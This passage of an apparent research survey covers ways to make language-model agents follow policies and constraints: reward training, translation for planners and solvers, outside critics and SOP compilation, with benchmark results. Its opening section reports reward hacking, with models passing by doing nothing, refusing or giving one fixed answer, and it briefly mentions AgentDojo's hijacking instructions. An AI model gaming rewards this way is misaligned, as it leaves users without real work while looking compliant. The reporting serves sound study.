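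The trained agent is clearly better, even though the reward didn't explicitly score confirmation. But it doesn't warn the customer that the change will lock the order or ask whether anything else needs changing, so it may have learned to confirm before acting without learning why confirmation matters so much here.

### Earning the reward by doing less

Rewarding a model for satisfying constraints might teach it to refuse requests or to write plans in which little could go wrong. For example, an agent can avoid breaking any rule about changing orders by never changing one.

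In CARL, a refusal gets no task reward, but it could still earn the bonus because a model is much more likely to write "I can't find a trip within that budget" when the query mentions a budget. Qi and colleagues discuss the risk that a model inflates the bonus, and they limit it with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They don't report how often their models refuse or how full the plans are. In the one pair of plans they print, the baseline's invalid plan has 18 meals and 11 attractions over the week, while CARL's valid plan has 12 meals and 3 attractions. On a day with a drive of less than two hours, CARL's plan includes only dinner. One pair is too few to establish a pattern, but it shows that a plan with few activities can count as valid.

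Partial credit is easier to exploit. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on TravelPlanner that learned to give the same response to every query, because this satisfied enough of the easy constraints to score well. The original reward checked the hard constraints only after a plan had met all the easy ones. The revised reward checked each hard constraint as soon as the plan met the matching easy one.

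The problem with MUA-RL is that an agent can pass some of its training tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained on these tasks and dropped the requirement to tell the customer certain facts, which can only have made doing nothing more likely to pass. Their 32-billion-parameter model rose from 18.5% to 46.5% on the airline tasks, from well below the do-nothing agent to slightly above it. Much of that gain could come from making fewer changes, but Zhao and colleagues don't report separate results for tasks that require a change and tasks that forbid one. Inaction doesn't adequately explain the retail gain, from 47.6% to 72.6%, and the trained agents also handed fewer customers over to a human.

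*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a program to check each call in an agent's own runs against a written policy, then trains the agent to prefer the compliant runs. Yu also counts the calls that change something, to test directly whether an agent avoids violations by making no changes. On 20 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with three attempts at each, one trained agent made no changes at all. It broke no rule about changes and scored 31.7%, ten points more than the untrained model.

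Yu's main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Training cut the share of runs with a forbidden call from 37.2% to 10.3%, while success on tasks that require a change stayed at about 21% on average. In one run, however, success on these tasks rose from 12.9% to 23.7% in an office setting and fell from 64.3% to zero in travel, where the agent had stopped creating calendar events.

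The same method gives better evidence of transfer than CARL does. An agent trained only on banking and travel made forbidden calls in 16.7% of office runs, down from 34.8%, although the office rules were new to it. Most of the reduction involved tools that the office shares with travel.

Yu concludes that the training runs must cover each restricted action in both permitted and forbidden situations, or the agent may learn to avoid the tool. For the shirt order, the agent would practise address changes on both pending and locked orders. Even that may not be enough, because the travel agent stopped using calendar events even though the runs Yu collected included 25 legitimate uses.

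## Translating constraints for a planner or solver

A developer can leave the planning to a program instead of training a model to plan better. A classical planner quickly finds the right sequence for the two changes to the shirt order, but only after someone has written down their preconditions and effects. A language model can do this by translating the rules and the request into a formal language. A planner or solver then searches for a plan that fits. The search rarely goes wrong, so the method's success depends mostly on the accuracy of the translation.

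### One added sentence

Researchers have mostly tested such translations on standard puzzles, some of them decades old, which a model has probably seen many times in training. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) adds a one-sentence constraint to each puzzle to make it less familiar. In its benchmark, CoPE, the model either writes the plan itself or translates the problem and the constraint for a solver, which then finds the plan. In both cases, a program checks the plan against a formal version of the constrained problem that the researchers wrote by hand.

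In BlocksWorld, one of the puzzles, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them on the table, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. CoPE sorts constraints into four categories, and each changes the plan differently.

| Category | Added constraint | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Unstack red, put red down, pick up blue, stack blue on red |
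| Initial | All three blocks start on the table | Pick up blue, stack blue on red |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | Unstack red, put red down |
| Action | After moving red, move yellow immediately | Unstack red, put red down, pick up yellow, put yellow down, pick up blue, stack blue on red |
| State | No stack may ever be more than one block high | No plan exists |

Initial and goal constraints replace part of the puzzle. Action and state constraints are more like the policies a customer-service agent must follow, because they restrict how the agent may reach its goal. The state constraint in the table makes the task impossible, since the goal is a stack of two blocks.

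In formal terms, an action constraint removes some plans from the set of valid ones. If *a*ᵢ is the *i*th move in a plan *L*, the constraint about the yellow block removes

{L : aᵢ = move(red) and aᵢ₊₁ ≠ move(yellow) for some i}

Here, picking up a block and setting it down together count as one move. The original four-step plan belongs to this set because the blue block moves directly after the red one.

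A classical planner can't use the condition in this form, because a precondition depends only on the current state and not on the previous move. The translation has to add a fact that records that move. For example, setting red down could add the fact "yellow due", and setting yellow down could delete it. Both lifting any other block and reaching the goal would require "yellow due" to be absent. Once red is on the table, the arm can't lift blue. It has to lift yellow first and put it back on the table, because anywhere else it would cover red or blue. In the shirt order, "items modified" can block the address change in the same way.

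The standard formal language for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In one CoPE problem, the constraint is "Do not stack block1 on top of block2". The correct PDDL declares a new relation, "do-not-stack", makes its absence a precondition of stacking, and lists block1 and block2 as a forbidden pair in the start state. If a model omits the declaration, the planner will usually report an error, but if the model omits the pair, the planner returns a plan with no sign that the rule is missing.

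### Planning against translating

Huang and colleagues wrote 100 constraints for BlocksWorld and 100 for CoinCollector, a game in which the player walks through a house to find a coin. They paired each constraint with one problem. They also made two harder versions of BlocksWorld. One has 50 blocks in every problem, and the other replaces all the names with meaningless ones such as "object1" and "action3".

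They had the models write PDDL and three other formal languages. PDDL3 extends PDDL with a section for constraints on the whole plan. The models also wrote Python code for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "until". In LTL, the rule that the player must visit the corridor before the pantry takes one short line, (¬pantry) U corridor, where U means "until".

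The first version of the study covered DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The current version adds Gemini-3-Flash, plus DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and then with the constraint, first averaged over all seven set-ups and then for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest. For the PDDL columns, the model translated the plain problem, then edited its translation to add the constraint.

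| Dataset | Plans itself, average | Writes PDDL, average | Plans itself, Gemini | Writes PDDL, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 66 → 32 | 53 → 31 | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 |
| CoinCollector | 85 → 45 | 57 → 29 | 93 → 57 | 88 → 57 |
| 50 blocks | 33 → 16 | 32 → 19 | 97 → 42 | 71 → 43 |
| Meaningless names | 24 → 10 | 89 → 28 | 88 → 25 | 100 → 55 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halves the average score of models that plan for themselves on each of the four datasets. Translation scores fall about as much in most cases, and more when the names are meaningless. Without a constraint, meaningless names greatly lower the scores of models that plan for themselves, probably because these models had been relying on their memory of BlocksWorld. Translation scores higher on average with meaningless names than on ordinary BlocksWorld. With the constraint added, translation still leads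 on the problems with meaningless names, but its lead shrinks from 65 points to 18.

Planning is clearly better on CoinCollector, which has only two kinds of action. Planning and translating are about even on the other two datasets, although Gemini scores 15 points higher on BlocksWorld when it translates. Each score comes from 100 problems, so a gap of less than about ten points for a single model could easily be chance.

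A model that translates can also use the solver's error messages to repair its translation. When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three repair attempts, the average on constrained BlocksWorld rose from 31% to 37%, above the 32% for models that planned directly. But those models had only one attempt and no error messages, so the comparison favours translation.

The choice of language mattered a lot. On plain BlocksWorld, no model except Gemini solved more than 6% of the problems when writing Z3 code without repairs. PDDL3, which should suit constraints best, did worse than ordinary PDDL, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen too little of it in training. With LTL, which they tried only on CoinCollector, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without constraints and 44% with them.

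The models that planned directly broke the new constraint, ignored the preconditions of ordinary actions or wrote plans for problems that had no solution. The models that translated the problems made more syntax errors when a constraint was present, especially in PDDL3. After repairs, most of the remaining errors were semantic. In PDDL, the usual mistake was a missing or wrong relation, like the "do-not-stack" relation above.

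### Trip planning with a solver

Translation has produced much higher scores on TravelPlanner, the benchmark of trip requests used to train CARL's models. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests, each with at least one plan known to work. A valid plan must pass eight commonsense checks and up to five that depend on the request, such as budget and room type. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 0.6% of the requests when it had to look up flights and hotels itself, and for 4.4% when it had all the information in its prompt.

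In the second setting, GPT-4 never repeated an attraction, but it met its lodgings' minimum stays in only about a third of the plans and usually went over budget. The minimum-stay and budget rules both depend on several days at once, so a choice of hotel on the first night can break them even if nothing looks wrong that day.

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model write code for the Z3 solver instead of an itinerary. The model first lists the steps for encoding the request, then turns each step into Python that looks up the travel data and passes the constraints to the solver. For a five-day trip to two cities, for example, the code requires the first of three journeys to fall on day one, the last on day five and the second in between. The prompt includes three worked requests.

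| Method | Valid plans, 180 validation requests | Valid plans, 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, planning directly | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, planning directly | 10.0% | – |
| Mistral-Large with solver | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 with solver | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 93.3% | 93.9% |

GPT-4 almost always failed on its own but succeeded more than 90% of the time with the Z3 solver. Most of GPT-4's difficulty was therefore in the search, which Z3 does exhaustively. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large scored 26 points apart with the same solver, so the quality of the translation still matters a great deal.

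A solver can also show that no valid plan exists and identify which constraints conflict. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips. The model suggested changes to the requests to simulated travellers, most of whom refused to give up one particular requirement. It found a feasible trip within ten suggestions in 78.6% of cases, compared with 25.2% without a solver. This would also be useful in customer service, where an agent often has to tell a customer which part of a request is impossible.

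### Outside critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes instead that the model suggest a complete plan and that outside programs, called critics, each check it against one kind of constraint. If the critics find any faults, a controller gathers their messages into a new prompt and the model tries again. The developer only has to write the checks, which can be much easier than describing the whole problem to a solver, but the model has to find a valid plan without a solver's help.

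In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied this method to TravelPlanner with up to ten rounds per request. GPT-4-Turbo's share of valid plans rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. A follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* by Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), reports rises from 8.3% to 23.9% for GPT-4o and from 4.4% to 25.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hao and colleagues cite 65% for the same framework with o1-preview. A model trained to reason seems to make much better use of the critics' messages, though it still scored well below the solver.

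The model achieved these gains with an advantage that a deployed agent wouldn't have. The critics were the benchmark's own checking code, so the model could submit its plan to the grader up to ten times and get feedback on its errors. The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo write the critics. They report that its code needed only small corrections, but give no scores for a system that uses that code.

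The framework is meant to guarantee that every plan it approves is correct according to its critics, so it has to withhold any plan that still fails after the last round. But in the first TravelPlanner test, it delivered a plan for every request, and only about a fifth passed.

### TravelPlanner in 2026

Purpose-built systems now do very well on TravelPlanner, while general models on their own still struggle. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2025) splits the task among several model-based agents and reports an average of 42.7%. *TriFlow* (2025) uses separate stages for retrieval and planning and up to eight rounds of refinement. With GPT-4o, it reports 91.1% on the validation requests, close to the solver's 93.3%. GPT-5, without such a system, did far worse in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

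Requests with many constraints are still hard for some newer methods. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports valid plans for 36.8% of requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for a ReAct agent.

TravelPlanner's requests are also unusually easy to translate. Xie and colleagues chose the dates, budget and other requirements first and had GPT-4 turn them into sentences, so the translating model mainly has to recover a short list of known items. *ChinaTravel* (Shao et al., 2026) collected requirements from 1,154 people. Agents that combined a language model with formal methods satisfied the constraints for 37.0% of these human requests, about ten times the rate for language models alone but far below the scores on TravelPlanner.

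*TREK*, a newer benchmark by Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from CARL's), shows another limit. It tested 15 language-model agents on 533 solvable trip requests. The best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid plan for 46.2% of them, and the median agent for 6.6%. Many requests come from travellers, such as families with children, who need certain facilities but don't ask for them. GPT-5.6 met these unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it passed each of the other kinds of check at least 86.7% of the time. A solver wouldn't help here unless the model inferred the need and included it in the translation.

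### Constraints that limit the search

The methods described so far use formal constraints either to define the whole problem or to check a finished plan. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) uses them during the search. Its model turns a request into pairs, each with an intention and a constraint that a program can check. In the board game Risk, the intention might be to strengthen a border, and the constraint to place five troops on a particular territory.

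The pairs then guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best. If A(*s*) is the set of actions available in state *s*, and κ is the current constraint, the search may add only the actions in

A_κ(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : κ(a) = 1}

where κ(*a*) is 1 if the action satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The search never explores what might follow from a forbidden action, so it has fewer branches to consider.

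The main test used 1,053 descriptions of Risk strategies, each paired with troop placements a person chose to match it. The score is the distance between the system's placements and the person's, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Constraint pairs, no search | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
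| Search, no constraint pairs | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Search with constraint pairs | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Writing out the constraints had no effect by itself, and searching without them made the results worse. Doing both gave the best results for all six models in the study, though for GPT-5.2 it was only slightly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Translating the request into a formal optimisation problem gave the worst results for five of the six models, possibly because a player's rough strategy has no single correct formal version.

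Gains elsewhere were mostly small. With GPT-4.1, the share of working programs for 3D designs rose from 94.5% with plain search to 95.5%, a difference of two designs out of 200. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 82.2% to 83.1%. The largest gain for GPT-4.1 was on graduate-level science questions, where the method scored 70.2% and the next best method scored 67.1%.

Alrashedy and colleagues also compared filtering during the search with filtering afterwards, on 100 Risk examples. Filtering during the search improved the distance from 0.86 to 0.75 and cut the time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. When they deliberately put wrong troop numbers into up to 30% of the constraints, the results got gradually worse. They list wrongly extracted constraints and overly strict ones among the main causes of failure, but don't say how common each is.

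A filter on single actions would not be enough for the shirt order, because it would keep the branch that changes the shirt first. The search would reveal the problem only if it also simulated the lock. The method can also fail on tasks with prerequisites, because its final checker removes any remaining forbidden actions without replacing them, and later steps may depend on those actions.

### A correct plan for the wrong problem

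A solver guarantees its answer only for the problem as translated. If a model's translation of the retail policy omits the fact that changing an item deletes the order's "pending" status, the two changes look valid in either sequence, and the solver may well return the one that locks the order too early. If the model instead applied the once-per-order rule in its strictest sense, the solver would find no valid plan, and the agent would refuse a request that the shop allows.

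In Hao and colleagues' tests, most failures were visible because the system returned no plan rather than a wrong one, so an agent could respond by trying again or asking for help. With Claude 3 Opus, 61 of the 1,000 test requests failed, 46 with no plan and 15 with a wrong one. With Mistral-Large, 301 requests ended without a plan and 21 with a wrong one. Not all of these failures were translation errors, because the solver ran out of time on 1.3% of the requests in the two sets.

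Translation fails much more often in CoPE. Even with editing and repairs, Gemini-3-Flash failed on 24% of the constrained BlocksWorld problems and 43% of those in CoinCollector. The problems are small enough that a solver should nearly always succeed with a correct translation, so most of these failures are probably translation errors.

Some faulty translations may also go unnoticed, because CoPE checks only the plan. In the problem that forbids stacking block 1 on block 2, the translation could omit the rule and the solver could still find a shortest plan that obeys it. Huang and colleagues found no such case in 20 samples and call the rate negligible. But if one in ten samples had this fault, a set of 20 would still contain none about one time in eight.

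The gap between the two studies is most likely due to how much help the models had. Hao and colleagues' examples included code for almost every kind of constraint in TravelPlanner, so the model mostly had to fill in new cities, dates and prices, whereas in CoPE it often had to invent a way to express a rule it had not seen before. When Hao and colleagues' three models first summarised each request in a fixed format, their scores rose to 98.9%, 98.3% and 84.4%. When GPT-4o reworded all the instructions and examples, GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% to 86.7%.

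Translation is easier for a customer-service agent than for the models in CoPE, because the agent's policy stays the same from one customer to the next. Its developers could translate the policy once, check the result by hand and leave the language model to translate only the customer's request. Some systems go further and compile the planning model from the tool definitions without a language model.

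## Compiling a written procedure into a program

A company that has formal versions of its rules can give them to a planner, or it can turn them into a program for the language model to read and follow. The program spells out what to look up, in what order, and when to refuse. This approach needs no search for a plan, because the order already comes from the company's standard operating procedure (SOP), a document that sets out the checks and steps that come before an action.

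### SOPBench and SOP-Bench

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents follow such procedures in seven simulated customer-service domains, including a bank, with 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. Each procedure is written both as code and in ordinary language, but the agent sees only the ordinary-language version. The benchmark turns the code into a graph that links each action to its prerequisites, then checks the agent's actions against that graph.

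An action's conditions can combine in four ways. The benchmark's first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), illustrates them with a motor vehicle office.

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Single | To renew a vehicle, the customer must have valid insurance for it |
| And | To book a driving test, she must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test |
| Or | To identify herself, she must give her password or her social security number |
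| Chain | To renew her insurance, the agent checks first that she has a registered vehicle, then that it is insured |

Varying which conditions hold produces several tasks from one rule. For example, the agent should book a driving test if the customer meets every condition for it, but decline in a refusal task, where she misses at least one.

To pass a task in *AgentOrca*, an agent must never take an action whose conditions are unmet, must look up whether each condition holds before it acts, and must leave the database in the correct final state. An agent that skips a check and guesses right therefore fails, whereas τ-bench's final-state scoring would not detect the skipped check. Each request has a single target action, so the benchmark tests prerequisites and refusals but not cases like the shirt order, where one change blocks the next. Among the 18 models that Li, Huang and colleagues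 tested in 2025, reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, while other strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50% of the tasks.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon benchmark separate from the unhyphenated SOPBench, has 2,411 tasks built from procedures that industry experts wrote for 12 business domains, such as patient intake and dangerous goods. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average score in that paper, 72.4%. In the newest results, from *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026), Kimi K2.5 used rewritten procedures and, in 85.5% of trials, answered correctly and called at least half of the expected tools. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the benchmark's scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls and so accepts some incorrect runs (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, *MENTOR*, 2026).

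### From a tree of conditions to a program

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler for SOPBench. The compiler reads each action's tree of conditions and the benchmark's list of tools that can verify each condition. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, and produces programs for 830 tasks in about a tenth of a second.

Each program has a process function for the customer's goal, such as applying for a credit card. The process function calls rule subroutines, which usually cover one condition each. A rule subroutine states the condition in the benchmark's wording and names the tools that can verify it. The agent must then return a verdict and the tool output that supports it. If a required condition fails, the process function instructs the agent to refuse before reaching the action.

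The compiler keeps the order of a chain. For an ordinary "or", the program has the agent check every option before deciding. When the options have a fixed order, the agent stops at the first one that succeeds.

Some lookups work only after the customer has logged in, so the login has to come before a check that may not mention it. The compiler finds these hidden prerequisites by repeating one step. Let *R* be the lookups needed to verify the action's conditions, Γ(*A*) the logins and other authentications that a set of calls *A* requires, and *G*(*X*) the calls that carry out the authentications in *X*. Starting from an empty set *X*₀, the compiler computes

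X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Γ(R ∪ G(Xₖ))

until the set stops growing. Suppose one check requires an administrator password, and the tool that accepts the password requires an ordinary login. The first round adds the password, the second adds the login, and the third adds nothing. The program then puts the login first, the password second and the check third.

The compiler does this work before the conversation starts, but only for logins and authentication. It doesn't represent delete effects, so it couldn't work out the sequence for the shirt order.

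### One function at a time

The agent could read the whole compiled program in its prompt, but Yu and colleagues also built a runtime that tracks the agent's position in the program and shows it only the function it is working on. In the bank domain, the official rules take up about 10,000 characters on every turn, while the displayed function averages about 570. The agent moves through the program with one extra tool, which accepts commands such as "call", "return" and "fail".

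In one of the bank tasks, a customer applies for a credit card:

1. The runtime displays the process function. Its first line tells the agent to collect the username, total assets and monthly income, and to ask for anything missing instead of inventing it.
2. The next line calls the rule that the username must exist. The agent issues the call, and the runtime displays the rule in place of the process function.
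3. The rule names two tools that can verify the username. The agent uses one of them and finds that the username exists.
4. The agent returns "true", with evidence. The rule asks for the tool's name, its arguments and an excerpt of its output, and tells the agent not to give a verdict without an excerpt.
5. The runtime displays the process function again, now with the result filled in and the position moved forward to the application.
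6. The agent submits the application and reports the outcome. If the application fails, the program tells the agent to pass on the reason and never to retry with altered values.

If the username had not existed, the process function would have told the agent to refuse and cite the evidence.

The agent can still submit the application immediately, because every tool stays available. The runtime only logs what happens, so a developer can see afterwards if the agent skipped a check. Yu and colleagues left the tools available because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in more than one valid order, but they recommend a hard block for irreversible actions. The runtime also depends on the agent to report its own progress, while some other systems have a second model follow the procedure as a workflow graph.

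### Three ways to present the same rules

To separate the effect of the compiler from that of the runtime, Yu and colleagues gave agents the rules in three forms: the benchmark's official text, the whole compiled program, and the same program shown through the runtime. The tasks, tools and simulated customer were the same for all three. The table gives the percentage of the 125 bank tasks that each model passed.

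| Model | Official text | Whole program | Program with runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

Compiling the rules helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini a great deal and didn't lower any model's score. The runtime raised DeepSeek's score by another 6.4 points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 26.4, far more than compilation had raised it.

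DeepSeek passed 28 more tasks with the runtime than with the official text, and 27 of these were refusal tasks. It handled 68.6% of the 86 refusal tasks correctly with the official text, 93.0% with the compiled program and 100% with the runtime. On the 39 tasks where it should act, its scores were 74.4%, 71.8% and 76.9%, so it didn't improve by refusing every request.

GPT-4o-mini got worse at both. With the runtime, it completed 9 of the 39 permitted actions, down from 27 with the whole program. Some of this loss comes from strict scoring, because the model often kept running checks after it had carried out the request. In 19 of its 64 failures, it broke no rule and reached the right final state but was marked wrong for its sequence of calls. Counting those as successes would raise its score to 64.0%, still 11 points below the whole program without the runtime.

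Yu and colleagues removed nine of the bank domain's 134 tasks before comparing the arms, because the earlier runs they used for screening contained no successes on the three goals those tasks involved. They later confirmed simulator faults for two of the goals. The third, opening an account, does work, and their own audit lists 8 successes in 50 earlier attempts at it. Even if all nine tasks count as failures, DeepSeek scores 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%, so the exclusions don't explain the gains.

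Each score also comes from a single attempt per task, so it doesn't measure reliability the way τ-bench's pass^k does. When Yu and colleagues repeated the runs, the runtime again helped the strong models and harmed the weak ones.

### Counting wins and losses

A gain of 6.4 points on 125 tasks is only eight tasks. Because every task ran both with and without the runtime, Yu and colleagues could compare the results in pairs. Tasks with the same result both times don't favour either version, so only the others count. DeepSeek passed nine bank tasks only with the runtime and one only without it, a ratio of 9:1. If the runtime had no effect, each of these ten tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

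p = 2 × [C(10, 0) + C(10, 1)] / 2¹⁰ = 22/1024 ≈ 0.021

The same comparison across more domains gives a clearer picture. The last column shows the approximate effect on the overall score.

| Model | Domains | Passed only with runtime : only without | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 58:19 | +5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 7 | 75:31 | +5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 41:30 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 59:237 | −28 |

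The runtime clearly helped the two strong models, DeepSeek and Qwen3.7-Plus, but Qwen2.5-7B lost far more than they gained. The overall result for Qwen3.6-27B could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B (18:3), DeepSeek (16:6) and Qwen3.7-Plus (20:3) all gained in healthcare, where procedures have long series of conditions that tools can check one at a time. The runtime made almost no difference to these three models in the university domain.

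The coin-toss calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks with the same goal use nearly the same program, so one well-written program can improve results on several tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each goal as a single unit. The gains across seven domains remained significant for both strong models (p = 0.004 for each), but DeepSeek's gain in the bank domain alone did not (p = 0.19). The five-point average gain across domains is therefore much better supported than the bank result.

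### Content and code

The compiled program differs from the official text in both content and format. It adds which tools verify each condition, where the logins go and a requirement for evidence, and it is written as code. To separate the effects of content and format, Yu and colleagues also wrote the official rules as code and the compiled rules as prose. The table gives bank scores obtained without the runtime.

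| Version of the rules | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Official content, prose | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Official content, code | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Compiled content, prose | 88.0 | 68.0 |
| Compiled content, code | 86.4 | 68.8 |

For DeepSeek, either change alone brings nearly the full improvement, and combining them adds nothing. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B doesn't clearly benefit from any version, and it loses almost 13 points when the official rules appear as code. That loss may be overstated because the labels around the rules were in Chinese. With English labels, the drop was 5.6 points, which could be chance. Good prose therefore seems safer than code, since it did as well for both models once the necessary content was included.

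The official text doesn't tell the agent which tool verifies which condition, but this seems to explain only part of its lower score. Appending that information raised DeepSeek's score to 76.8%, still about ten points below the compiled program. Schabert and Peters found something similar on SOP-Bench with an older model, DeepSeek V3.2. Appending tool information to the original procedures raised its score only from 60.8% to 61.5%, while rewriting them so that each step named its tool and parameters, with explicit thresholds and exceptions, raised it to 82.6%. In both studies, the information helped much more as part of the relevant step than in a list at the end.

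The gain from compiling may be smaller outside SOPBench. The benchmark generates its official text automatically from the same condition trees that the compiler reads, and the text loses some of their structure, such as the order in which to try alternatives. Part of the gain therefore comes from repairing that loss. A policy that a person has written carefully may need less repair.

A company with only a policy document also can't use the compiler directly, because someone first has to write the condition trees and match each condition to its tools. That brings back the risk of missing a rule during translation without noticing. Yu and colleagues ran one industrial workflow, for supply-chain price quotations, on the same runtime, but they wrote that program by hand and didn't compare it with an ordinary agent.

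### Showing the current step and hiding the rest

The runtime requires the agent to make extra calls to record its progress, shows it the current function and hides the rest of the program. Two further experimental arms help separate the effects of these changes.

In the first, the agent had the whole program in its prompt and still had to make the bookkeeping calls. This had no clear effect on the overall score of any of the three models tested. In the second, the runtime put the current function at the top of the prompt and left the whole program below it. The table shows DeepSeek's results on 819 tasks from all seven domains.

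| Tasks | Whole program | Current function first, rest visible | Current function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2 | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| Should act | 91.7 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Should refuse | 86.3 | 91.3 | 93.9 |

About three fifths of the total gain came from putting the current function first, and the rest came from hiding everything else. The second effect is less certain because it rests on a 36:20 split (p = 0.044) and is not clear in any single domain. Both effects are confined to refusals.

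On the bank tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 68.8% to 55.2% when the current function came first with the rest of the program still visible, and to 54.4% when the rest was hidden, so hiding the rest explains almost none of the drop. In the bookkeeping arm, the model scored 74.4%. It refused correctly in 97.7% of refusal tasks, up from 79.1%, but completed only 9 of the 39 permitted actions, down from 18. The average is misleading because more than two thirds of the bank tasks are refusals, so an agent can score higher while completing fewer permitted actions.

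Displaying less text didn't reduce computation either. DeepSeek processed an average of about 169,000 prompt tokens per bank task with the runtime, compared with 86,000 with the whole program and 110,000 with the official text. Each step through the program requires another call to the model, which processes the conversation again.

### Knowing the place and keeping to it

Yu and colleagues tested whether a weak model loses track of its position in a program that it sees one function at a time. They paused four models mid-run and asked them to describe the program's current state. All four, including both models that the runtime had harmed, scored between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1 and always identified their position correctly.

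To gauge how well the models kept to the program, the researchers counted the calls each agent made after it had carried out the customer's request. The two models that the runtime harmed made 0.37 and 0.57 more of these calls per task with it than without it, while the other four made between 0.14 and 0.49 fewer.

The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in two of the models. In successful runs, DeepSeek gave the current function about as much attention as its length would predict. Qwen2.5-7B gave it only 15% of that amount in its own runs, but 87% when the researchers presented the function in a clean context. This fits the idea that the weaker model can use the function but tends to overlook it in a long conversation. With only two models, the measurements don't establish that overlooking the function causes the failures.

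Based on these results, Yu and colleagues advise developers to compile first and to turn on the runtime only for models that pass a test for this kind of discipline. Their count of extra calls can't yet serve as that test, because the strong models' range overlaps with GPT-4o-mini's. In repeat runs, the strong models also made slightly more calls after finishing, by 0.09 and 0.15, while GPT-4o-mini's excess was as low as 0.12 in one run. The count also requires running the model with and without the runtime, and a developer who has done that can compare the success rates directly.

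The dependence on model strength may not hold for every kind of guidance. On SOP-Bench, Schabert and Peters had a server release each step of a procedure only after the agent reported finishing the previous one. The small model, Ministral 3 8B, benefited most. The share of trials in which it answered correctly and also called at least half of the expected tools rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. Most of that gain came from replacing correct guesses with answers that followed the procedure. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The three stronger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of overall accuracy. The losses were largest in procedures with many branches, where it helps to see later steps.

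The two systems differ in what controls the order of steps. In this second study, the server does, and the agent only carries out each step and reports that it has finished. In *Compile, Then Page*, the agent has to call each rule, return a verdict and choose the branch itself, which may be more than a small model can manage while also talking to a customer. Nobody has yet tried both systems with the same model and tasks.

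## Tracking a policy workflow with a separate verifier

In PolicyGuide, which Kang and colleagues published in August 2026, a second model does the bookkeeping that *Compile, Then Page* left to the agent. This verifier reads the conversation, works out how far each of the customer's requests has got in the company's procedure, and sends the agent a note on what to do next. The agent itself is still an ordinary loop.

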